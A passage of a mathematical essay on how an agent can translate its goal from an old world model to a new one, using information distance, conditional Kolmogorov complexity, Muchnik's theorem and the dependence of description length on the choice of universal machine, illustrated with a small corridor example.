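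The prefix version has an advantage for an agent that changes models more than once, because its max distance satisfies the triangle inequality up to a constant. The distance from the first model to the third is at most the sum of the distances for the two steps, plus that constant. The plain version satisfies the inequality only up to a logarithmic term. Neither version is precise enough to settle a near-tie such as the 0.15-bit difference between M23 and M45, because even the constants are likely to be much larger than that.

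An agent could also keep two separate one-way programs. *Information disclosure in the framework of Kolmogorov complexity* (2021) examines whether each can be as short as possible while the pair together takes no more bits to describe than the information distance. A theorem of Andrei Muchnik implies that this is possible. An agent that wants to translate in both directions therefore doesn't need a longer program for the direction its goal depends on.

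### When the new model refines the old

Suppose the old model is a string of 100 random bits, and the new model is a string of 1,000 random bits that begins with those 100. A short program can recover the old model by deleting the last 900 bits, so K(old | new) is close to zero. K(new | old) is about 900, and so are the sum distance and the information distance. Both symmetric measures therefore count all the new detail, although an agent needs none of it to work out what its old goal referred to. For example, the extra 900 bits might describe neutrons when the goal was only to count carbon atoms.

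Bennett and colleagues prove a more detailed version of their theorem that splits the two-way program into two parts. If K(new | old) is larger than K(old | new), the parts are a string q of about K(old | new) bits and a string d whose length is the difference between the two. The program gets from the old model to the new one by appending d to the old model and applying q, and it gets back by applying q and erasing d. In the example, q is nearly empty and d contains the 900 bits of detail. The agent uses only q to interpret its old goal.

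Biologists have a similar problem when they compare genomes of different sizes. The bacterium *E. coli* has a genome of about 4.8 million bases, and its close relative *H. influenzae* has about 1.8 million. The difference in length dominates the information distance between them, so *H. influenzae* comes out closer to *A. fulgidus*, a remote species with about 2.2 million bases. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, corrected for size by dividing by the larger of the two complexities. The result is the normalized information distance:

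e(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The normalized distance runs from 0 for identical strings to 1 for unrelated ones, apart from small error terms. Li and colleagues point out that if the distance is e, then 1 − e is the number of bits the two strings share for each bit of the more complex one. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) repeats this interpretation. The 100-bit and 1,000-bit models share 100 bits out of 1,000, so their normalized distance is 0.9.

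Other denominators work less well. Dividing by the length of the strings breaks the triangle inequality. Dividing by K(x, y), the complexity of the pair, gives two unrelated strings of equal complexity a distance of only 1/2.

The table below compares four possible successors to the 100-bit model. The figures assume all strings are random apart from the stated overlap, and omit constants and logarithmic terms.

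| New model | K from old to new | K from new to old | Sum distance | Max distance | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits, including the whole old model | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 bits, including the whole old model | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 0.99 |
| 100 bits, 20 of them from the old model | 80 | 80 | 160 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 100 bits, unrelated to the old model | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 1 |

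The unrelated model has a much smaller max distance from the old one than either refinement does. Normalizing corrects this, but the closest model is still the third, which has lost four fifths of what the old one contained. The normalized distance also puts the 10,000-bit refinement almost as far away as an unrelated model, because the numerator is still the larger of the two lengths and so counts new detail as distance.

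The new-to-old column is the relevant one for interpreting an old goal. Dividing its entries by K(old) gives the fraction of the old model that the new one lacks. This fraction is 0 for both refinements, 0.8 for the third model and 1 for the last.

Suppose an agent's designers tell it to consult them whenever its new model is more than 500 bits from the old one. If the agent uses the max distance, it will both stop for harmless refinements and carry on after its old model has disappeared entirely.

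The normalized distance would be hard to use as an alarm in any case. We can approximate K from above, but Bauwens cites a proof that no function we can approximate from above or from below is always less than 0.5 away from the normalized distance. Since that distance runs from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 does as well in the worst case. In practice, researchers therefore replace K with the length of a real compressor's output.

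### Both directions in the corridor

Counting the bits that describe new detail does less harm when the two models are fixed and we are choosing only the bridge, because most of that count is the same for every bridge. In the corridor, the new-to-old direction is worse for choosing a bridge, even though it is the direction we need for the goal.

Suppose the receiver now has the five-cell model and the sender describes the four-cell one. For each old cell and action, the receiver finds the new cells that the bridge assigns to that old cell, sees where the action leads from each, and translates the results back into old cells. With M23, old cell 2 corresponds to new cells 2 and 3. A step left from these leads to new cells 1 and 2, which correspond to old cells 1 and 2, so the sender needs one bit to identify old cell 1 as the correct result. The step right from old cell 2 needs another bit,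 and the receiver predicts everything else correctly.

The number of wrong entries can be anything from 0 to 8 for the eight transitions and from 0 to 4 for the four sensor readings, so stating both numbers takes log₂ 9 + log₂ 5 ≈ 5.5 bits, even though both are zero. Adding two bits for the map and two for the choices brings the total to about 9.5 bits, compared with 19.5 bits for describing the new corridor from the old one.

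M45 also makes no wrong predictions in this direction and needs two one-bit choices, one for the step left from old cell 4 and one for its sensor reading. M12 and M34 are mirror images of M45 and M23, so all four maps have the same length in this direction. Their lengths differ only in describing the new corridor, by 0.15 bits, and adding the two directions leaves that difference unchanged. K(old | new) can therefore measure how much of the old model survives, but it doesn't help decide which new cell is which.

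De Blanc's criterion is also symmetric, but more than three quarters of the 9.9 bits for his best pair of maps come from predicting the new corridor with the old one. The translated utility function uses only φ, but φ⁻¹ affects every transition term in the score, so the need to place the extra cell influences the choice of φ.

### When symmetry is wanted

Measuring only from old to new has the opposite weakness. Suppose the old model has 1,000 bits and the new one keeps 100 of them. K(new | old) is then nearly zero, because a short program can delete the rest. The fit would look almost perfect under a two-part code, even if the agent's goal concerned something in the 900 missing bits. For example, if the old corridor model recorded the colour of each wall and the new one does not, an agent that wanted to stand beside a red wall has lost its goal, but this loss does not make the residual any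 longer.

The sum and max distances are both large in this case, as they are when the new model adds detail, so either can be used to detect that one model has concepts the other lacks. Logicians have a comparable measure for theories. *Distances between formal theories* (2018) defines the conceptual distance between two theories as the minimum number of concepts that separate them, and proves that classical and relativistic kinematics are at distance one. Because these distances are symmetric, they don't show which theory has the additional concept. That doesn't matter for measuring how different two theories are, but an agent with a goal in one of them needs to know.

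Bennett and colleagues consider all symmetric distances that a computation can approximate from above and that do not place too many strings close to any one string. They prove that the max distance never exceeds any of these by more than a constant, so two objects that are close under one of them are also close under the max distance. A photograph and its negative differ in every pixel, but their max distance is tiny because a short program can invert the pixels. For the same reason, a corridor model with left and right exchanged throughout is very close to the original. The small distance correctly reflects how similar the models are, but an agent that wants to stand at the right end of the corridor still needs a bridge that exchanges left and right.

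One could instead take the smaller of the two lengths to try to ignore irrelevant detail. Vitányi and colleagues describe using this min distance in a system that answers questions from web statistics. The system was asked which city Lake Washington is by. With a normalized max distance, it ranked Bellevue above the better-known Seattle, because so much of the information about Seattle has nothing to do with the lake. It ranked Seattle first when it used a normalized min distance.

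The min distance is dangerous for a sequence of world models because it can switch direction between steps. Suppose the first model has 100 bits, the second adds 100 unrelated bits, and the third keeps only the added ones. The min distance is zero at both steps, although the third model contains nothing of the first. Always counting the bits needed to recover the earlier model from the later one avoids this. The first step still needs none, but the second needs 100. Chater and Vitányi note that conditional complexity satisfies the triangle inequality when the direction stays fixed. The bits needed to recover the first model from the third are therefore at most the sum of the two steps, up to a constant.

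## Why the shortest translation program does not fix a map between states

K(old | new) is the length of the shortest program that produces the whole old model when given the new one. A bridge translates one state at a time, and the shortest program need not contain a bridge or anything from which an agent could work one out.

Suppose the old corridor has a million cells and the new one has a million and one. A short program can read the new model's tables, count the cells, and print the tables for a corridor with one cell fewer, which recovers the old model exactly. But a million different maps from the new cells to the old ones keep the cells in order and merge one pair of neighbours, and the program fits all of them equally well. Specifying one of these maps would take about 20 more bits, so the shortest program would not do it.

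Running the conversion program on states instead of whole models does not fix a map between states, because the definition of K(x|y) only constrains what the program does with the input y.

### Two programs that agree once

*Conditional complexity and codes* (Muchnik, 2002) includes an example that shows how different two shortest programs for the same translation can be. Let x and y be independent random strings of n digits. One program contains x and prints it whatever the input is. Another contains p = x XOR y, which has a 1 wherever x and y differ, and flips those digits of its input. Both programs turn y into x in about n bits, the minimum for unrelated strings. Yet x and p have no information in common, so knowing x without y does not help predict any digit of p.

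Four-digit strings are too short for program lengths to mean much, but they make the disagreement easy to see. Let y = 0110 and x = 1011, so p = 1101.

| Input | Printing program | Flipping program |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1011 | 1101 |
| 0001 | 1011 | 1100 |
| **0110** | **1011** | **1011** |
| 0111 | 1011 | 1010 |
| 1001 | 1011 | 0100 |
| 1111 | 1011 | 0010 |

The programs agree on 0110 and disagree on the other 15 inputs. If the strings name states, an agent that uses the printing program as its bridge gives every new state the utility of old state 1011, so it has no reason to prefer any action to any other. With the flipping program, each new state has its own old counterpart, so old states that differed in utility have counterparts that differ in utility. Of the 2⁶⁴ functions from four-digit binary strings to four-digit binary strings, 2⁶⁰ send 0110 to 1011.

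### Fingerprints of the target

One could try to single out one of the shortest programs by requiring that it also be simple given x, a property taken from Muchnik's main theorem. By that theorem, for any strings x and y of fewer than n digits, there is a string p of length K(x|y) that is simple given x and, together with y, is enough to recover x. Both statements hold to within a constant times log n bits. (At this precision the plain and prefix versions of complexity coincide.) In the example, the printing program is simple given x because it contains only x, but the flipping program is not.

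The proof uses hashing, which assigns a short fingerprint to a long string. Let m be K(x|y). Programs of at most m bits can produce fewer than 2^(m+1) strings from y, and x is one of them. The sender transmits an m-bit fingerprint of x. The receiver generates the candidates from y, computes the fingerprint of each, and keeps those that match. Muchnik shows that a small family of fingerprint functions always includes one that gives few candidates the same fingerprint as x, so O(log n) more bits are enough to pick out x. If every function in the family failed, x would belong to a set of exceptions so small that it would have a description from y shorter than m bits, which contradicts the definition of m.

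*Variations on Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem* (Musatov, Romashchenko and Shen, 2018) emphasises that the sender hardly needs to know y, and compares the theorem with the Slepian–Wolf theorem, its counterpart in classical information theory. An agent's designers could therefore store a fingerprint of the old model before anyone knew what the new model would be, provided they could guess how many bits the fingerprint would need. But the agent would recover the old model by testing whole candidate models against the fingerprint. It would never match a new state with an old one, so the theorem's program is even less like a bridge than the flipping program is.

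The extra property does not make the program unique either. Muchnik remarks that if y and z are independent random strings of the same length, and x is y followed by z, then z and y XOR z both meet all the conditions, even though they are unrelated to each other. (His text has y in place of z, which cannot be right because the receiver already has y. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) gives the correct pair in a similar example.) If y = 0110 and z = 1101, then y XOR z = 1011. One program appends 1101 to its input, and the other appends the input XOR 1011. Both turn 0110 into 01101101, but given 0000, the first produces 00001101 and the second produces 00001011.

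The choice also arises for related strings. Muchnik (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity and cryptography*, shows how to send b to someone who knows a while telling an eavesdropper as little as possible. The sender XORs the fingerprint of b with a fingerprint of a, padded or cut to the same length. The recipient recomputes the fingerprint of a, cancels it to recover the fingerprint of b, and uses that to find b. This message has the minimal length K(b|a), and if a is at least as complex as b, it gives an eavesdropper no information about b, up to logarithmic terms. So when a translation takes many bits and its input is at least as complex as its output, one near-shortest program can be computed from the target alone, while another contains no information about the target.

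Programs for the two directions can be just as unrelated. Bennett and colleagues left open whether one can always choose a shortest program from x to y and a shortest program from y to x that share no information. Vereshchagin and Vyugin (2002) took up the question in *Independent minimum length programs to translate between given strings*, and Muchnik calls his theorem a partial answer to it. *Information Distance in Multiples* uses Muchnik's theorem to show that such programs exist, up to a term logarithmic in the complexity of the pair. For a pair with a million bits of complexity, that term is some multiple of 20 bits, so the result is informative only for programs much longer than this.

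In the four-digit example, two such programs are "print 1011" and "print 0110". A new state that goes through both comes back as 0110, whatever it was at the start. De Blanc's two maps nearly restored an old state after a round trip because his criterion scored them together. Minimising the length of each program separately does not link the two programs in this way.

### One target, many inputs

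Muchnik also extends the theorem to several inputs with the same target. One program can compute x from either y or z, and its length is the larger of K(x|y) and K(x|z), plus O(log n). Romashchenko and Shen (2012), in *Topological arguments for Kolmogorov complexity*, state the result for up to n inputs, each at most n digits long. A single string p works for all of them, and an input that already contains more information about x needs only a shorter initial segment of p. The designers' stored fingerprint could therefore work for a list of possible new models.

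The extension fails for very large families of inputs. In his paper on cryptography, Muchnik takes an incompressible string y of n digits and all the inputs from which some program of fewer than n/2 bits can produce it. A single program p that works for all of them needs about n bits. The proof applies p to itself. Some input in the family has a complexity of only about n/2, and p turns it into y, so p reduces the complexity of y to about n/2. Adding a few bits of advice to p therefore gives an input that belongs to the family, and p must turn this input into y too. Since p and the advice are enough to produce y, and y is incompressible, p has about n bits, which makes it no shorter than a program that prints y.

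These results do not make the map between states more definite. If the input states share a target, the program sends them all to that target, which the printing program already does.

### Long maps that do not shorten

An agent could instead start with a good bridge and trim it, hoping to reach a short program that keeps the bridge's structure. Muchnik, Shen and colleagues prove in *Non-reducible descriptions for conditional Kolmogorov complexity* that trimming can fail. One of their constructions uses a finite field with 2ⁿ elements, in which n-bit strings can be added and multiplied. The map sends every string a to b = p₁a + p₂, so it covers all inputs, as a bridge should. Stating p₁ and p₂ takes 2n bits. If p₁, p₂ and a are random and unrelated, a program that just prints b takes about n bits.

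Someone who has both the map and a can easily write the printing program by applying the map to a and seeing what comes out, but writing it from the map alone is hard. Removing 3i bits from the map, for any i up to n/4, takes about i bits of extra information, either to find the shorter version or to get b from it afterwards. With n = 1,000, cutting the 2,000-bit map to 1,400 bits takes about 200 bits of extra information, even though the shorter version only has to be correct for one pair.

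A more general theorem in the same paper covers almost every pair of strings. If a has complexity somewhat above n, and b still takes somewhat more than 2n bits given a, then for every length k a little above K(b|a) there is a k-bit description of b given a that can't be shortened by n bits without about n bits of extra information. Gradually improving a longer translation program may therefore never get close to the shortest one, so the place to look for the shortest one is in the two models themselves.

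### Programs that must halt on every state

A bridge has to return an old state for every new one, since otherwise the translated utility function has gaps. The shortest program from y to x only has to halt on y, and it may run forever on other inputs. Total conditional complexity rules this out:

CT(x|y) = min { length(p) : p turns y into x and halts on every input }.

Requiring the program to be total can make it much longer. Muchnik, Mezhirov and colleagues (2010), in *Game interpretation of Kolmogorov complexity*, prove that for every n there are n-digit strings x and y such that K(x|y) = O(log n), but every total program from y to x has at least n − O(log n) bits. This gap is nearly the largest possible, because a program that simply prints x is total and takes about n bits.

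The proof uses a game. An opponent lists total functions on n-digit strings, one at a time, up to at most 2ⁿ − 1 of them. We build our own function f one value at a time, and we win if f sends some y to some x and no listed function sends that y to that x. We start with any pair. Whenever the opponent lists a new function, we pick an unused input and give it a value that no listed function gives it. With four-digit strings, the opponent can list at most 15 functions, while we have 16 inputs and 16 values to choose from, so we can always reply.

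Now suppose the opponent lists every total function whose complexity is below n. A program given n can simulate both players, so f is simple and K(x|y) is O(log n) for the winning pair. But no total function of complexity below n sends y to x. The program for f is not total because, on an input that the game has not used, it keeps running in case the opponent lists another function. No algorithm can determine in general when the list is complete.

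The winning strings are not interesting in themselves, but Vereshchagin (2023), in *On information content in certain objects*, found the first wide gaps between naturally defined objects. One such object is the number of strings with complexity below n, which depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. A program of constant length can convert the number for one language into the number for another, if n may also shift by a constant. Yet for some pairs of languages and infinitely many n, every total program that does this conversion is at least (n − 5)/3 bits long.

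Such numbers encode which short programs halt, and a model of a corridor contains no such information. A bridge that is a table or a simple rule on a finite list of states is automatically total. The gap matters when someone uses conditional complexity to estimate how long a bridge must be, because the estimate can be close to zero even when every total map is long.

Requiring totality does not help to choose between the printing and flipping programs, because both halt on every input. Requiring a one-to-one map would exclude the printing program, but this too can require a longer program. Muchnik, Mezhirov and colleagues show that whenever n is greater than 2k, there are two n-digit strings with complexities of about k such that every one-to-one map on n-digit strings that sends one to the other has a complexity of about 2k, whereas a program that prints the target has a length of about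 k. The requirement would also exclude every bridge from five cells to four.

### Requiring one map to work on many pairs

The printing program fails once a second state must map to a different counterpart. Suppose the bridge must also send 0100 to 1001, which the flipping program already does. For long strings that follow the flipping rule, a program that lists the answers needs about n bits for each pair. The flipping program needs about n bits in total, so with two pairs it is already about half as long as the list.

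The length of the shortest program that performs two translations is hard to predict from the lengths for each translation alone. Vereshchagin and Muchnik (2011), in *On joint conditional complexity (entropy)*, study the shortest program that turns a into c and also turns b into d. They prove that no formula in the ordinary complexities of these strings, conditional or unconditional, gives its length. The length is at least that of the shortest program for the harder translation and at most about the sum of the lengths for the two, but an agent has to look for the joint program to find out where in that range it falls.

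Even with several pairs, more than one short rule can fit. Read the four-digit strings as binary numbers, and consider the rule "add 5, and subtract 16 if the result is 16 or more". It sends 0110 to 1011 and 0100 to 1001, just as flipping by 1101 does. The two rules also agree on 1100 and 1110 but disagree on the other twelve inputs. An agent that had checked only those four states would have no evidence for either rule over the other.

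A random sample of states is a better test. In Muchnik's paper on cryptography, a fixed function and a random one from strings of 1.3n digits to strings of n digits agree on about one input in 2ⁿ. An unrelated map is therefore unlikely to pass even one additional check. Most maps that pass the test agree with the correct bridge almost everywhere.

Counting the short programs shows how many checks are enough. A map that is wrong on at least a fraction δ of the states passes m independent random checks with probability at most (1 − δ)^m. There are fewer than 2^L programs shorter than L bits, so the probability that any of them is this inaccurate and still passes is below 2^L(1 − δ)^m. For programs under 100 bits and δ = 1%, about 7,600 checks bring this probability below one in a thousand.

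This guarantee requires someone who knows the right answers, and it covers only states drawn in the same way as the sample. An agent that maximises utility does not visit states at random. If a map is wrong on 1% of states and gives some of those too high a utility, the agent will head for the overvalued ones.

In the small corridor, the sensor readings pair new cell 1 with old cell 1 and new cell 5 with old cell 4. All four order-preserving maps satisfy both pairs. Requiring new cell 2 to go to old cell 2 excludes M12, and requiring new cell 4 to go to old cell 3 excludes M45. Four of the five new cells then have a fixed counterpart, but the two remaining maps, M23 and M34, send new cell 3 to different old cells. The two-part code also leaves these two maps tied.

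## How the choice of coding language changes the winner

M23 and M34 tie exactly because they are mirror images, and M45's description is only 0.15 bits longer. That margin comes from one way of listing errors, and other reasonable codes remove or reverse it. Switching to a universal programming language does not settle which map wins, because there are infinitely many such languages, and the choice among them can change which of two bridges has the shorter description.

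### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Take two universal machines, U and V. Universality here means that each machine can run an interpreter for the other. For example, there is a string v such that U, given v followed by any program p, does exactly what V does with p. If p is V's shortest program for x, then v followed by p is a program for x on U. Hence

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a,

where a is the length of v. Exchanging the machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b, where b is the length of an interpreter for U that runs on V. Neither constant depends on x. This is the invariance theorem. It also holds for conditional complexity, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states, because the interpreter can pass the extra input along.

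The theorem does not apply to every machine that can compute everything. A machine that runs U's programs only if each digit is written twice can compute whatever U can, but every program becomes twice as long, so no constant bounds the added length.

The theorem limits how much the complexity of one string can change between machines, but two strings can still swap order. Switching from U to V can lengthen one string's shortest program by up to b bits and shorten another's by up to a bits, so their order is certain to stay the same only if the gap is greater than a + b. A bridge's total is the sum of two program lengths, one for the map and one for the residual, so the threshold doubles to 2(a + b). If each interpreter is 500 bits long, one bridge must beat another by more than 2,000 bits before we can be sure that the ranking does not depend on the machine.

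*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) describes the choice of machine as usually irrelevant, since most inequalities in the theory hold only up to an additive constant. That is a good reason for mathematicians not to worry about the choice, but it matters to an agent choosing between two maps whose description lengths differ by less than the constant, because a different machine could reverse which map is shorter.

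### A machine on which any bridge wins

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of how much a string's complexity can differ between two universal machines. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly needs about a million bits to print s. A second machine prints s when its input is 0. When its input begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is universal because the single digit 1 serves as an interpreter for the ordinary machine. On the second machine, s has a complexity of one bit, and every other string needs exactly one bit more than on the ordinary machine.

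We can build a machine that favors a given bridge f in the same way. Given the old model, the program 0 prints f. Given the old model and f, the program 0 prints the new model. With any other side information, 0 does nothing, and programs that begin with 1 work as they do in Müller's example. The total code length for f is then two bits. Any other bridge needs at least two bits for the map and two for the residual, so f has the shortest total.

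This works even for the map that sends every new cell to old cell 2, whose residual alone took 34.6 bits in the corridor. The theorem still holds for the rigged machine, with a constant large enough to cover the difference.

### Three codes for the same corridor

A rigged machine is easy to dismiss as a trick. But M23 and M45 change places under codes that nobody would call rigged.

M23 makes two wrong predictions, both about transitions. M45 also makes two, one about a transition (the step left from new cell 5) and one about a sensor reading (new cell 4 gives "neither", but the old model predicts "right end"). Correcting the wrong entries and choosing between merged cells takes 6 bits with either map, so the total code lengths differ only in the bits used to specify where the wrong entries are.

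The original code names the set of wrong entries in each table separately. M23 has two wrong entries among the ten transitions, which gives 45 possibilities, and M45 has one wrong transition and one wrong reading out of five, which gives 10 × 5 = 50. A second code lists the wrong entries one at a time. M23 then has 10 × 10 = 100 possibilities, while M45 still has 50. A third code treats all 15 entries as a single table and names one set of wrong entries in it. Each map has two wrong entries, so each has 105 possibilities.

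| How the code locates wrong entries | M23 | M45 | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set for each table | log₂ 45 + 6 ≈ 11.49 | log₂ 50 + 6 ≈ 11.64 | M23 |
| One entry at a time | log₂ 100 + 6 ≈ 12.64 | log₂ 50 + 6 ≈ 11.64 | M45 |
| One set across both tables | log₂ 105 + 6 ≈ 12.71 | log₂ 105 + 6 ≈ 12.71 | Tie |

If the agent's goal is to stand at the right end, M23 gives a utility of 1 to new cell 5 alone, and M45 gives it to new cells 4 and 5. An agent that starts at the left end and uses M45 can stop after three steps instead of four. The choice of how to delimit a list of errors can therefore determine whether the agent walks to the end of the corridor.

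Listing entries one at a time is wasteful, because it uses about a bit to record the order of the two errors, which doesn't matter, and leaves room for naming the same entry twice. This is a fair reason to reject that code, but doing so doesn't restore M23's lead. Once we include the map and the number of errors, coding the errors as a single set across both tables gives the shortest messages, about 18.7 bits for either map against 19.5 for M23 in the original code. The single set needs only one count, from 0 to 15, instead of two. M12 is the mirror image of M45, so choosing the code by how well it compresses would produce a four-way tie.

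Suppose instead that the message marks every entry as right or wrong, with code lengths based on an expected error rate of p for transitions and q for sensor readings. M23 has one more wrong transition than M45 and one fewer wrong reading, so its message is shorter exactly when p is greater than q. If p is 1/5 and q is 1/10, M23 wins by 1.17 bits. If we swap the two rates, M45 wins by the same amount. Choosing the code therefore means judging whether the old rules for movement or for the sensor are more likely to fail. An agent might have evidence about that, but it would have to come from something other than the bit count.

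### How many near-ties there can be

There is a limit to how many programs can come close to the shortest one. Suppose N different programs print x, and none is more than c bits longer than the shortest. If we feed a prefix machine random coin tosses, it runs a given program of length L with probability 2^(−L), so it runs one of these N with probability at least N · 2^(−K(x)−c). By the coding theorem, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out, the machine prints x with probability at most C · 2^(−K(x)), where C depends only on the machine. It follows that

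N ≤ C · 2^c.

The same argument works for programs that receive the old model as input. The limit is loose, since it doubles with every extra bit, but a real case can come near it, such as the corridor that grows from a million cells to a million and one. A short program adds a cell. For each of the million pairs of neighbours, another program first specifies that pair as the one to merge, in about 20 bits, and then adds the cell. That makes a million programs within 20 bits or so of the shortest, which is near the limit because 2²⁰ is about a million.

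This count also depends on the machine. In *Searching for shortest and least programs* (2019), Calude, Jain and colleagues construct universal machines that have at most one program of each length for each string. On such a machine, at most c + 1 programs lie within c bits of the shortest. There are still a million ways to merge two cells, but the machine lacks most of the programs that specified them.

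No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but an algorithm can list candidates that are sure to include a good one. Bauwens, Makhlin and colleagues prove in *Short lists with short programs in short time* that, for any standard universal machine, an algorithm can turn a string of n digits into a list of at most a constant times n² candidates. At least one of them prints the string and is at most a constant number of digits longer than the shortest program that does. The obvious list would have about 2ⁿ entries. Their method gives each string a small set of possible labels in advance. It then runs all programs in parallel, and whenever one prints a string x, it assigns x a free label of about that program's length. The list consists of the possible labels for x, translated into programs, so the algorithm can write it down without waiting to see which label x receives.

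The n² rate is also provably the best possible. If the list must contain a shortest program, its size depends on the machine. Some standard machines still allow lists of about n² entries, while others require about 2ⁿ for infinitely many strings.

If an agent's new model is 1,000 bits long, n² is a million candidates, which is few enough to store. But the agent can't tell from the list which candidate is the good one, and some of the others may run forever. Even the good candidate is guaranteed only to print the new model, and it may do so without mapping any states.

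### Whether the split between structure and noise survives

In a two-part code, the bridge describes the structure and the residual describes the rest. Researchers have tried to use this division to define a string's sophistication, meaning how much structure it contains.

*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) gives a standard definition of sophistication. A model of x is a finite set S that contains x. Describing x using S takes K(S) bits for the set and log₂|S| bits to pick out x from it. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among all such sets for which this total is within c bits of K(x).

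A small change in coding language can change the sophistication a lot, because a model qualifies only if its total code length is within c bits of K(x). Suppose K(x) is 1,000 and c is 5, so the limit is 1,005. One model takes 100 bits and gives a total of 1,004, while the set containing only x takes 1,000 bits and gives a total of 1,001. Both qualify, and the sophistication is the size of the smaller model, 100. If another machine adds three bits to the first total and changes nothing else, that total becomes 1,007, the first model no longer qualifies, and the sophistication rises to 1,000.

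Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans argue in *The problem of Sophistication* that such jumps are a real possibility. They describe universal machines that add an arbitrarily large penalty to every model except the single-string sets, so that all the information in x counts as structure. Some other machines always select a model that simulates any program but stops after a huge number of steps, and then almost nothing counts as structure. The step limit depends on the program and grows extremely fast. This model has a constant size, always halts, and compresses almost every ordinary string about as well as anything can. Their paper *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) concludes that it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively.

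Bédard, by contrast, calls the method robust, because different principles for choosing models and different classes of models lead to essentially the same measure. This conflicts with the objection less than it seems to, because Bédard's argument concerns the principle and the class of models, whereas the objection concerns the machine. Changing the machine can make the sophistication at one fixed c jump, but it cannot move the curve of sophistication against c far, because it shifts each model's length and total by at most a constant. In the example above, the 100-bit model qualifies again once c reaches 7.

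A bridge has to map states to states, so it avoids the all-purpose simulator, but the choice of bridge still depends on the cut-off. If an agent accepts the simplest bridge whose total is within five bits of the best, a change of three bits can lead it to a completely different bridge. An agent that keeps the whole curve can at least see that this might happen.

### Whether evidence outweighs the constant

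The usual reply to worries about the reference machine is that enough data will outweigh any constant. For predictions, this is a theorem. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) considers a predictor that averages the forecasts of many others, giving the i-th a starting weight of w(i). Its total error, measured in bits, exceeds that of the i-th predictor by at most −log₂ w(i), whatever the data. A machine that gives the best predictor a weight of only 2^(−1000) therefore adds at most 1,000 bits of error in total, or a thousandth of a bit per observation over a million observations.

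The corridor shows when this helps with bridges. Suppose again that the agent decides each step by tossing a coin, and the sender reports the cell it reaches and the sensor reading there, without first correcting the old model's tables. M23 then needs about 1.32 bits per step and M45 about 1.89, so M23 would make up a handicap of 1,000 bits in fewer than 1,800 steps. (If the sender reports only the cells, M45 needs 0.97 bits per step and wins instead.)

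But after a dozen or so steps, it takes fewer bits to correct the tables once and for all. From then on, both maps come with an exact copy of the new model and make identical predictions. In the original code, M23 stays 0.15 bits ahead however long the agent walks. More data can separate two maps only while the agent keeps predicting with an uncorrected old model, which an agent that has adopted the new model has no reason to do.

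The choice of language also matters more for action than for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that puts nearly all its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so, and it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards.

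Leike and Hutter note that an extra incentive to explore can reduce this problem. An agent with the wrong bridge is worse off, because walking up and down the corridor will not reveal whether new cell 4 deserves a utility of 1.

### The search for a privileged machine

If some machine were the natural one to use, we could measure the length of every program on it. Müller looked for one by comparing how easily machines imitate each other. In his example, it takes one digit to make the rigged machine imitate the ordinary one, but about a million to do the reverse. He therefore defined a random walk over all universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random digit and the walk moves to whatever machine it now behaves like, taking only steps that lead to universal machines. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how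 natural that machine was, and it would spend very little time at rigged machines.

Müller shows that the walk never settles by constructing a sequence of machines in which the i-th moves on to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). A walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28.8% chance of following the sequence forever.

Some smaller collections of machines do have a stable pattern, but no single collection stands out. Renaming the outputs of all the machines in one collection by a fixed computable rule gives another collection that is just as stable. If the rule swaps the strings that stand for M23 and M45, for example, the two maps swap probabilities. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will run into this freedom to rename outputs. Choosing the simplest names would again require a language in which to measure simplicity.

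A more modest proposal is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from an agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. The restriction also gives little protection against machines rigged to favour something simple. Leike and Hutter's bad prior needs only about 10 extra bits in one direction when ε is 1/1000. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the policy and of a program for the reference machine, and a policy of always doing nothing is very short. Similarly, rigging a machine for a bridge takes little more than writing down the bridge, so a limit on interpreter length would exclude machines that favour enormous lookup tables but not ones that favour M45, which takes ten bits even as a table.

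Fixing the code in advance prevents deliberate rigging, but designers could have fixed any of the three corridor codes. All three are simple enough to state in a sentence, and only one selects M23.

### Counting relative to the old model

Giving both machines the old model as input does not remove the dependence on coding language. Programs get shorter because they no longer have to describe the old model, but *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) shows that the invariance theorem for conditional complexity still has a constant of its own. The machine rigged for f already received the old model as input, and all three corridor codes already describe the new corridor relative to the old one.

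Bad maps, however, do badly under all of these codes. If every new cell goes to old cell 2, the residual is 34.6 bits in the original code, 69.1 if the code lists errors one at a time, and 38.1 if it names a single set. In each case, that is at least 16 bits more than for any of the four order-preserving maps. Designers could therefore fix a margin in advance, say ten bits for models this small, and let the agent discard only maps that lose by more than that under every code they consider reasonable. In the corridor, all four order-preserving maps would remain, and the agent would have to average over them or ask someone what "the right end" was supposed to mean.

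## Lossy bridges from a detailed model to a coarse one

Any map from five cells to four sends at least two new cells to the same old cell, so an agent that sees the corridor through the bridge cannot tell those two apart. That loss is small, but a model made of atoms has far more states than a model made of people and furniture, and a bridge between them has to discard almost everything. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon began, treats the choice of what to discard as a trade-off between the number of bits the bridge keeps and a penalty for the resulting errors.

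### Rate and distortion

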